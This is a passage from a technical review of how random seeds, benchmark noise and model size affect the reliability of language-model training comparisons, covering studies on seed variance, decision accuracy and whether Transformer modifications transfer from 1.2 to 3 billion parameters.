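The standard deviation across seeds averages 0.67 points over the 14 scores. It exceeds the standard error from the choice of questions on five of them, including MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The paper describes seed variation as generally well below the 95% confidence interval from the choice of questions, but this compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors, which makes seed variation look relatively smaller than it is.

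On the multiple-choice tests that the two studies share, Allen-Zhu's gaps of 1 to 3 points at 1.3 billion parameters correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 1.1. At 7 billion parameters, the standard deviations range from 0.2 to 0.8. So models about five times larger varied only slightly less, if at all. The larger models also had twice as much training data and a fixed data order, so size may not be the reason for any drop.

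The fixed data order is probably the less important of these differences. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times with new initial weights and a new data order, five times with only new weights, and five times with only a new order. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072. If the variances from the two sources added, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Changing either one alone seems to produce most of the variation, though five runs per condition can't establish small differences.

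### Averages, settings and predictions

When repeating full training runs is too expensive, researchers sometimes repeat only the last part. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished its training three times, each time on different data. The standard deviation across the three versions was 0.1 to 0.9 points on individual tests and 0.1 points on the average of ten tests. Their method, which puts a document's web address before its text, raised that average by 1.0 point, so they consider a single run of each recipe good enough.

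I would treat the 0.1 as a lower bound.

The three runs share their initial weights and first 144 billion training tokens, so comparing them can't reveal a run that went wrong early. The average score is also steady only because the individual test scores varied independently. If noise of the reported size is independent across tests, the average of ten tests would have a standard deviation of 0.16, close to what Gao and colleagues found. Averaging would not have steadied the Pythia results at 410 million parameters, where one bad seed lowered all the scores together.

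An average score can also be stable across seeds when one of the tests in it is not. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models train on artificial strings of matched brackets before training on any language. With three seeds, this raised the average of several tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. These gains varied less than the baseline scores, which were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so one seed would not have shown whether the treatment helped, though it would have been enough to measure the average gain.

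Training settings can affect the variation between runs more than model size plausibly could. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained three times, each time on a different random sample of text repeated many times. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0002 with the smallest batches and lowest learning rate, and 0.0032 with the largest batches and highest learning rate. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the difference is roughly fifteenfold at a single model size.

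The best evidence that larger models are more stable concerns their predictions rather than their scores. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differ between models trained with different seeds. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After an initial phase, the models converged sharply, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution.

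This doesn't carry over directly to test scores. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that common tokens and function words such as "the" converge faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. The answer to a test question usually depends on content words, so two models can agree on most of the text they predict and still answer the question differently.

| Source | Model size | Runs | What differed | Spread |
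|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 10 per size | Initial weights and batches | Mostly consistent accuracy, two failed runs at 410 million |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 5 per condition | Weights, data order or both | Standard deviation of loss 0.007 to 0.008 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | 8 | Weights and data order, or weights only | Gaps of 1 to 4 points, or 3 to 9 with written answers |
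| Gao and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 3 | Data in the last 10% of training | Standard deviation 0.1 to 0.9 per test, 0.1 on average |
| *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* | 7 billion | 10 | Initial weights | Standard deviation 0.2 to 2.2 per test |

### Fine-tuning seeds

In an early study, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues varied the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds separately. They used BERT, a type of model that researchers fine-tune to classify text. They pretrained ten models at each of five sizes, from BERT-Mini with four layers to BERT-Large with 24 layers and about 340 million parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times. Their main test was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size.

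Individual answers were much less stable. Two BERT-Large models with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers to 8.6% of the questions, compared with 7.2% for BERT-Mini. Zhong and colleagues therefore split the variance of the mark on each question into a part from pretraining and a part from fine-tuning:

| Model | Pretraining part | Fine-tuning part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
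| BERT-Mini | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| BERT-Small | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| BERT-Medium | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| BERT-Base | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| BERT-Large | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

The variance from pretraining shrinks with model size while the variance from fine-tuning grows, and their sum hardly changes. This accounts for the constant spread in overall accuracy. The MNLI set used here has about 9,800 questions. If each answer varied independently, the standard deviation of the accuracy would be √(0.053/9,800), or 0.23 points, which matches the measured value. The seeds changed scattered answers instead of making whole runs better or worse, so a longer test would reduce this noise.

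Some of the decline in pretraining variance comes from higher accuracy, since a model that is always right can't vary. Zhong and colleagues allowed for this by comparing questions of equal difficulty for each model, and they repeated the analysis on two other tasks and with a continuous measure. Larger models still generally had higher fine-tuning variance, and BERT-Large still generally had lower pretraining variance than BERT-Base. The order of the other sizes changed with the task and the measure.

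The Greek fine-tuning runs behaved very differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model with about 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, three times. The standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The second run scored 68.7, which was 7.5 points below the first, mostly because its logic score was 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 in the other runs. The overall score is an average of three subjects, so logic accounts for almost 7 of the 7.5 points.

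In the logic test, the model must label each statement true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut the share of true statements recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two classes did not change. They interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer, not a change in its ability. If so, much of the noise floor in their study comes from a single decision threshold. A longer logic test wouldn't remove this noise, since the shift affects all the true statements together.

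More training runs can help, however. Every accuracy effect they measured was smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, but they could still distinguish one effect from seed noise, a 6.9-point difference associated with a second phase of training. They estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of comparing two single runs. A permutation test, which reshuffles the models' labels to see how often chance produces a difference that large, gave p = 0.0008.

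The 0.2 points for BERT and the 4.4 points here come from different tasks, marking and fine-tuning methods, so we can't conclude from them that fine-tuning noise grows with size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also leave open whether the routing in a mixture-of-experts model, which selects the part of the network that handles each token, amplifies differences between seeds.

### When runs split into two groups

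Most of the Greek runs and most of the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs appear stable, with occasional failures. The standard deviation describes such results poorly because few runs land near the average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that abilities that seem to emerge suddenly with size often show this two-group pattern across seeds.

Researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. Once a network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a larger size, where successes became the larger group. Someone who trained one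 network per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

Strict marking doesn't explain the split. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error measure based on the highest loss of any token in the answer. This supports the view that some jumps in ability are real, although the model size at which a jump appears in a single series may depend partly on luck.

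Testing this on large language models would require many expensive pretraining runs, so the study instead took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on mixes of news text and MMLU questions. It did this with 80 different resets for each mix. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion models scored either near 0% or at least 25%. Those near 0% did worse than guessing because they didn't give valid answers. All the 1.5-billion models scored around chance or better.

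At this mix, the larger model was clearly more consistent. However, the 1.5-billion model showed the same split when the share of MMLU questions was lower, and the 0.5-billion model stopped showing it when the share went above 20%. The size at which seeds matter most therefore depends on the training data. The experiment also can't show how much full pretraining runs would differ, since all 80 models kept the same pretrained weights everywhere else.

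A short calculation shows what two groups do to the variance. Suppose a share q of the runs succeeds and the average scores of the two groups lie D points apart. Then

Var(score) = average variance within the groups + q(1 − q)D²

With groups centred on 10% and 70%, so that D = 60, the second term gives:

| Runs that succeed | Average score | Between-group standard deviation | Chance that three runs all fall in one group |
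|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 13 points | 86% |
| 20% | 22% | 24 points | 52% |
| 50% | 40% | 30 points | 25% |
| 80% | 58% | 24 points | 52% |
| 95% | 67% | 13 points | 86% |

If training runs succeed more often as models get larger, seed variance first rises and then falls with size. A comparison of two sizes could therefore show an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on the sizes chosen. With few runs, a researcher may see only one outcome. When 5% or 95% of runs succeed, three runs will usually all succeed or all fail, and the estimated seed variance will be far too low.

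Comparing recipes takes a lot of compute in the middle of the range. If half the runs succeed, two runs of the same recipe will end up about 60 points apart half the time. A researcher would need about 90 runs of each recipe to detect an increase in the success rate from 50% to 70% with the usual 80% power.

Changes in the success rate can even reverse the trend in average accuracy. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as networks grew within some size ranges because the larger networks failed more often, even though the average among successful runs kept rising. A researcher with only a few runs per size could easily have concluded that size harms the ability to count.

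### Low variance at the floor and the ceiling

Seed variance can be low simply because nearly every run fails. The 435 small models stuck at chance on MMLU are an extreme case, and the 7-billion-parameter runs are a less obvious one. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* reports a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average score divided by the standard deviation between seeds. The ratio is 52 for MMLU and 46 for ARC-Challenge, which would make MMLU the more precise test, even though the models were guessing on it. The ratio counts the 25 points that come from guessing as signal. Dividing the spread between different models by the seed variation avoids this problem.

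Scores at the floor can also vary more than guessing would explain. If the ten models had guessed independently on each of the 14,042 MMLU questions, their standard deviation would have been 0.37 points. It was 0.57, possibly because different runs preferred different answer letters, and some letters are correct more often than others. Comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts instead gave the same models a score of 37.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 points.

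When scores are near zero on a test without guessing, there is little room for an effect, so even a small standard deviation can be large by comparison. The 7-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.23 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.21 on HellaSwag. But they solved only 1.5% of the MATH problems, so on the log-odds scale the seed variation on MATH is about fifteen times as large as on HellaSwag.

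The ceiling has the same effect. The share of reasoning in Greek was 1.00 in all three Greek runs, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that it was stable partly because it could not go any higher. They place more weight on the length of the reasoning, which had no such limit and stayed between 132 and 152 words while accuracy varied by 7.7 points.

### Sizes without repeated runs

Nobody appears to have published how much pretraining results vary by seed at frontier size. The ten 7-billion-parameter runs seem to be the largest set with published scores, but those models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026 and were trained on only 210 billion tokens. The MMLU score of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mix of data rose suddenly from chance at around 800 billion tokens. If the timing of that rise depends on the seed, scores compared around then could differ by many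 points, and the ten runs stopped too early to show it.

No study also seems to have followed one pretraining recipe with many seeds from small models to models with tens of billions of parameters. The two studies that cover several sizes stop at about 340 million and 410 million parameters. The studies of larger models each cover one size, with different data and different kinds of seed, so any trend between them is uncertain. The obvious obstacle is computing time. Gao and colleagues used 1,536 H100 GPU-hours for a single 1.6-billion-parameter run and 3,905 for an 8-billion-parameter run with half as many tokens.

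The missing measurement of seed-to-seed variation matters for claims about training recipes or model size, where a single run often has to represent each condition, but not for claims about one released model, such as how a prompt affects it. Sampling more answers from a finished model or comparing neighbouring checkpoints of one run can't replace that measurement, because neither includes a second model trained from a different seed.

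## Do small-model results hold at the next size up?

Without repeated pretraining runs at the largest sizes, researchers usually check a small-model result by training somewhat larger models once each to see whether the same recipe wins. The winner usually stays the same when the recipes' scores are far apart, but the order often changes when the gap is about as large as the gap between two runs of one recipe. With only single runs, researchers can't tell whether model size or chance caused the change.

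### How often two sizes agree

To study this question, *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 100 billion tokens each. A developer choosing between two collections for a large model can train a small model on each and use the collection that gives the better small model. Because *DataDecide* trained both small and large models on every collection, one can count how often that choice would have been right.

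*Signal and Noise* reuses these models and calls the result decision accuracy:

Decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and random guessing would order half of them correctly. Using models with 150 million parameters to predict the order at 1 billion gives a decision accuracy of 93% on ARC Easy, 89% on MMLU, 74% on HellaSwag and 55% on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations. *DataDecide* likewise reports that MMLU and ARC take much less compute to predict than HellaSwag, and that SocialIQA is hard to predict at every size.

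Part of the disagreement is just noise. Suppose one recipe is truly better by the same number of standard deviations at both sizes, and each recipe gets one run per size. If the noise is bell-shaped, the two sizes agree this often:

| True lead, in standard deviations of one run | Better recipe wins at one size | Both sizes give the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% |
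| 3 | 98% | 97% |

When the lead is one standard deviation, results at the two sizes disagree more than a third of the time, even though size doesn't change the effect. A reversal at the larger size is therefore weak evidence that the small-model result was an artifact. Agreement is also weak evidence of a real effect, since it happens half the time when there is no effect.

The 300 pairs presumably include many pairs of collections that differ widely in quality and are easy to tell apart. The 90% decision accuracy is an average over both these easy pairs and the close ones, so a half-point gain probably has worse odds than that of holding in a larger model.

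### Predicting which tests will agree

*Signal and Noise* asks whether a developer can tell in advance which tests will give the same order at a larger size. It uses two quantities:

Signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar amounts of computation

Noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / average of those checkpoints

The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second.

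Measuring noise between checkpoints takes almost no extra compute because the checkpoints come from a single run. To test whether it is a fair substitute for noise between runs, the paper compares the two using 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between runs, with R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

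These correlations are across tests, so they support using checkpoints to identify which tests are noisy. They don't show that noise between checkpoints is as large as noise between training runs on any particular test, so checkpoints still can't replace a second training run.

When models of 60 to 750 million parameters predicted how models would rank at 1 billion, decision accuracy was higher on tests with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (R = 0.791). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. R² is 0.626, or 0.57 in an appendix that compares ways of measuring signal, so the ratio leaves at least a third of the variation between tests unexplained. For example, HellaSwag's ratio among the 1-billion models is 11.8, higher than MMLU's 9.8, but the 150-million models predicted the ranking much less well on HellaSwag than on MMLU.

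The definition of signal may account for some of this. The gap between the best and worst models depends on only two of the 25 models, so one very bad collection of text can raise the ratio without making any other pair easier to separate. The paper tried more than 20 measures of spread, and several that use all the models did almost as well.

### Continuous scores and averaged checkpoints

Since a noisy or coarse score can hide which recipe is better, *Signal and Noise* also tried a different score, bits per byte. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table compares it with each test's usual score, such as accuracy or the share of programs that run correctly. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the decision accuracies are for predicting the order of those models from models with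 150 million.

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
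| Average score over 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

Ranking models by bits per byte instead of solved problems helps most on the mathematics tests. Small models solve almost none of these problems, so ranking them by the number solved is no better than chance. The bits-per-byte ranking mostly holds at 1 billion parameters. The small models therefore contained information that the number of solved problems didn't show, as in van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments with hints.

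However, decision accuracy uses the same score at both sizes, so the 90% for MATH means that bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts bits per byte at 1 billion. It doesn't mean that the small models predict which large model will solve more problems. For someone who cares about solved problems, a more repeatable score is useful only if it also tracks what the large model can do.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints helped less. The paper used models with 60 million parameters to predict how models with 1 billion would rank on bits per byte, averaged over the 30 tests. Averaging checkpoint scores at both sizes raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. On the 16 individual knowledge tests listed, the change ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.6.

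Adding questions also has limits. A random subset of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU. Within MMLU, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios did 2.6 points better than the full test. Half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so some of the noise may come from questions with wrong official answers.

### The ratio in larger models

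If larger models escaped the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would rise with size. *Signal and Noise* calculated this ratio for the open-weight OLMo 2 family at four sizes. It measured noise from the last 30 checkpoints of each model, and signal from the spread among at least eight open-weight models trained with about the same amount of computation.

| Test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
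|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| ARC Easy | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

Between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the ratio fell on 17 of the 18 individual knowledge tests and rose on six of the seven mathematics tests. On HellaSwag, the relative noise dropped by only about a quarter, while the spread between models shrank to less than a sixth of its earlier size, so the test separated the larger models less well. On MATH, the spread also shrank a little, but the relative noise fell from 25% to 4% as scores rose above the floor.

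Compression at the floor and the ceiling therefore shows up in the ratio too. These ratios come from models by different developers, which differ in much more than one training choice. A researcher comparing two similar recipes at 32 billion parameters will therefore probably have even less signal.

### Nineteen changes to the Transformer

Researchers use small experiments to choose network designs as well as training data. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, and researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to improve that design. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 of these changes on T5, a model with about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains vanished or fell within the variation between random seeds.

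Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other modifications. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each one on 23 billion tokens, using the same settings and data as an unmodified baseline, and compared average scores on 12 tests. They ran most modifications once and the baseline three times. The baseline runs scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

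Zhao, Lu and colleagues divided each modification's gain by this standard deviation to get a z-score. With 19 modifications, there is a 62% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one useless modification passes the usual 5% test. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Two improvements remained significant: Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal values.

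They then trained some of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, again on 23 billion tokens. The table lists those that had a positive result at 1.2 billion, and two of the failures.

| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | z-score at 1.2 billion | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.93 | 4.47 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | 0.67 | 3.19 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 2.51 | 1.39 |
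| Sandwich Norm | 0.51 | 2.45 | 0.99 |
| ReLU² | 0.49 | 2.36 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | 0.34 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | 0.23 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| AttnRes | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid Attention | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

QK-Norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, and GeGLU slightly changes the layers between attention steps. The result of combining them was within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters but ranked first at 3 billion. Keeping only the two statistically significant improvements from the smaller size would have excluded this combination and included a design that failed to train at the larger one.

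### A standard deviation from three runs

The z-scores at 1.2 billion parameters are less convincing than they look, because they treat the standard deviation of 0.21 points as exactly known. Three runs leave it very uncertain. The baseline's average is uncertain too, so the difference between one new run and that average has a standard error of 0.21 × √(1 + 1/3). Allowing for both gives

t = z / √(1 + 1/3) = z / 1.155

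with two degrees of freedom, for which the two-sided p-value is 1 − t/√(t² + 2).

HybridNorm's z-score of 3.19 becomes t = 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 before correction for the number of tests. The reported p-value was 0.027 after correction. A single run would need a z-score of about 5 to pass the uncorrected test. To pass the corrected one, it would need a z-score of 22.5, which is a difference of 4.7 points. Only three modifications reach 4.7 points, and all three made the model worse.

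Softpick has better support because it also had three runs. A test comparing the two sets of three runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, or about 0.10 after multiplying by 19. If all designs have the same seed variance, pooling the three designs that had repeated runs lowers the corrected p-value to about 0.01. Softpick's two later runs scored 49.05 and 49.31, close to the first run's 49.22, so the first score wasn't just luck. Its gain at this size is probably real, but whether it is significant after correction depends on the equal-variance assumption, which three runs per design are too few to check.

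The null results are uncertain as well. Even if the standard deviation were exactly 0.21 points, comparing one run with a three-run baseline would have a minimum detectable effect of about 0.7 points. Seven modifications had z-scores between −2 and 2, and some of them could easily bring a gain of half a point. The data support the claim that most modifications in the set don't bring a gain large enough for this design to detect, which is weaker than Zhao, Lu and colleagues' conclusion that most don't transfer.

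The noise floor may be incomplete. The paper describes the seed as changing both the initial weights and the data order in one place, but only the weights in another. It also cites a second training run of the baseline on different hardware, where the average changed by just 0.01 points, as evidence that hardware doesn't matter. But individual test scores moved by up to 2.9 points in both directions. If those changes were independent, the average would typically have moved by about 0.35 points, so the 0.01-point change looks like a coincidence.

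### Seven gains and one baseline

At 3 billion parameters, all seven modifications that had looked better at 1.2 billion and finished training beat the baseline again. Zhao, Lu and colleagues conclude that tests at 1.2 billion reliably show whether a modification helps, but not which one helps most. Seven out of seven seems like strong support, since seven fair coins all land heads less than 1% of the time.

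However, the seven gains aren't independent, because the baseline was run only once at this size and each gain is measured against that one score. If the baseline had an unlucky seed, all seven modifications look better. Even if no modification had any effect and the eight runs differed only by chance, the baseline would have a 1/8 (12.5%) chance of scoring lowest, which would make all seven gains positive.

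Averaging the gains doesn't remove the problem either. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, the average of m gains measured against one baseline has variance

σ² × (1 + 1/m)

The shared baseline run contributes σ² to the variance, no matter how many modifications one adds. With seven modifications, the variance is 1.14σ². If each modification had its own baseline run, the variance would be 2σ²/7, or 0.29σ².

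The size of the gains is more informative than their sign. The average gain rose from 0.50 points at 1.2 billion parameters to 1.17 at 3 billion. If σ were still 0.21 points, the standard error of the second average would be 0.22, and chance variation in the baseline could hardly explain all of that gain. A typical modification in this group probably helps a little. But nobody measured σ at 3 billion parameters, and a baseline run that went slightly wrong, as two of the Pythia runs at 410 million parameters did, would produce the same pattern.

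The increase from 0.50 to 1.17 is harder to interpret because the data can't separate three possible explanations for why all seven gains grew. Effects may become clearer in larger models, one baseline run may have come out about 0.7 points too low, or the shared training settings may suit the unmodified network less well at 3 billion parameters.

A few extra runs could show whether the baseline at 3 billion parameters was unlucky. The baseline could be trained twice more, with each run taking about three days on two eight-accelerator machines. Another option was to train Softmax-Cap, one of the modifications already in the set, at that size. It limits very large attention values, which almost never occur with texts this short, so it is practically a second baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, it scored 0.25 points above the real one. A gain of about a point at 3 billion would have shown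 that the baseline was unlucky, but Zhao, Lu and colleagues didn't train it at that size. They also didn't complete a 3-billion run for any of the mildly harmful modifications, so there is no evidence that a small loss remains a loss at the larger size.

The unlucky baseline doesn't affect the ranking of the seven, since it shifts them all by the same amount. Zhao, Lu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.27 between the rankings at the two sizes, although the scores in their tables give −0.43. With seven items, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, as one would expect if the seven were equally good. Their scores at 1.2 billion parameters have a standard deviation of 0.22 points, almost the same as that of three runs of the unmodified baseline. QK-Norm with GeGLU's rise from sixth of the seven to first may therefore have nothing to do with size.

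The two large failures are far bigger than any plausible noise. AttnRes, which replaces the usual shortcut between layers with a learned mixture of earlier layers, lost 6.1 points at one size and 6.7 at the other. Its developers report gains in a larger mixture-of-experts model. Those gains may be real, but the loss shows no sign of shrinking between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters.

### Training settings that stop working

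HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters, and more precise scores at 1.2 billion would not have revealed the problem. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tried three seeds, and each run broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 29%, but the timing makes bad luck less likely. So does HybridNorm's use of post-norm, which rescales some values after adding each layer's output to its input and has a known tendency to become unstable in deeper networks. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

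Two other modifications also failed at 3 billion parameters, and the learning rate was the same at both sizes. Zhao, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have made them work. The failures therefore show that these designs don't work at that size under this recipe, but not that any gain from HybridNorm depends on the model being small.

Lourie and colleagues found that randomly chosen settings are more likely to work well in larger models. The effective number of settings (the number of independent directions in which a change still affects the loss) also fell towards one as models grew from 4 to 268 million parameters. But a setting that worked in a small model may still fail in a larger one, because the larger share of good settings may not include it.

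Lourie and colleagues' own example concerns the weakness in HybridNorm. Researchers took about three years to settle whether a Transformer should use post-norm or pre-norm, which rescales values before each layer. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with at least 128 random settings per design and size. Pre-norm quickly became easier to tune as the models grew. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs still clustered around a worse result. Testing a single well-chosen setting per design would not have shown this difference.

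Such a search is feasible because training compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or about 65,000 at 4 million. A researcher may therefore learn more from many small runs than from one medium-sized run.

Pre-norm was better at every size near those tested, but the small models couldn't show whether it would stay better at much larger sizes. When Lourie and colleagues extended the two curves that far, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if they assumed each design had its own lowest possible loss, but not if they assumed both had the same one. Small errors in estimating that limit lead to larger forecast errors the further the curves are extended. The researchers advise trusting the comparison close to the sizes tested. They also restrict their method to changes in the model,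 because changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability that the method depends on.

### Low loss with scores near chance

Lourie and colleagues compare designs by loss because earlier work found that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss. Sigmoid Attention, which replaces softmax (the function that makes attention weights add up to one), appears to be a counterexample. Zhao, Lu and colleagues report that a model using it had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but averaged 32.2% on 12 tests, compared with the baseline's 48.3%. Guessing would average roughly 31%.

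They explain that without softmax the model can't concentrate its attention on a single word. That may be why accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 42% to nearly zero, but it's a less natural explanation for near-chance results on almost everything else. Their figures are also inconsistent, since the losses they describe on individual tests would average at most 11 points instead of 16.

The way they ran the tests is another possible explanation. Their version of Sigmoid Attention divides by the length of the text. They trained the model and measured its loss on blocks of exactly 1,024 tokens, but most test questions are much shorter, so the attention output could have been far too large during the tests. Nobody seems to have checked this.

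If that is the cause, the same mistake would also explain the 18-point loss at 3 billion parameters. Training and testing a larger model with the same code repeats any mistake in that code, and the results at the two sizes then agree because of the mistake.

### A gain that lasts and an explanation that doesn't

Before *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, researchers had tried a first phase of training on matched brackets, but only in models with at most 1 billion parameters and less than 2 billion tokens of ordinary training. They found that it helped and suggested that nested brackets teach the model something about grammatical structure.

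The new study tested this with four mixtures of training data at 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using 21 billion tokens. Averaged over the mixtures, training on brackets first raised the mean score on ten tests by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points. The scores of control models, which trained on ordinary text in that first phase, changed by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But the benefit depended on the data. On the OLMo3 mixture, the brackets lowered the mean score by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and made no difference at 3 billion.

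Grammar scores on BLiMP didn't follow this pattern. On a mixture called Marin, the brackets changed them by +0.3, +1.6 and −0.3 points as the models grew. With longer training at 3 billion parameters, the difference at individual checkpoints ranged from +3.1 to −15.5 points, while the ten-test average improved every time. A study with one checkpoint per model could have found either a small gain or a large loss in grammar.

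The paper calls a gain stable when its average over the second half of training exceeds its standard deviation between checkpoints. By this rule, 10 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture have a stable gain on the ten-test average, and only one has a stable gain in grammar. But all checkpoints in a run share the same seed, so a lucky seed can also produce a stable gain. Only one combination, Marin at 3 billion parameters, was run with three seeds, and its gain is the best-supported result in the study.

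The larger models also provided evidence against the idea that brackets teach grammar, because grammar scores did not improve along with the others. The ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text improved in all 12 combinations. Two other artificial tasks that require finding a specific earlier item worked about as well as brackets at 3 billion parameters, and one of them has no grammar. A task that only requires remembering which items have appeared lowered the average by 7.2 points. The paper concludes that the benefit comes from practice in retrieval. This explanation fits the results better than grammar does, but it rests on only four artificial tasks.

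The study trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Marin mixture, one with brackets and one without. The gain from brackets averaged 0.6 points over four stages of training, compared with 1.3 at 3 billion parameters. The gain may shrink with size, but the larger models also had a lower learning rate and fewer tokens per parameter. After 75.5 billion tokens, about 11 per parameter, their gain was 1.0 points. The 3-billion models gained 1.1 points at 7 tokens per parameter and 1.6 at 14. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether the remaining difference comes from size, the learning rate or the seed.

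## What happened when introspection was tested on large open-weight models?

Testing an effect in a finished model takes much less compute than training a new model for each recipe, so researchers can run such tests on open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

In 2026 researchers used large open-weight models to test a claim that some language models can notice when someone changes their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Two of the attempts used Llama-3.1-405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. One had no successes in 400 trials. In the other, the model reported some of the changes at every layer where the researchers made them.

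### How concept injection works

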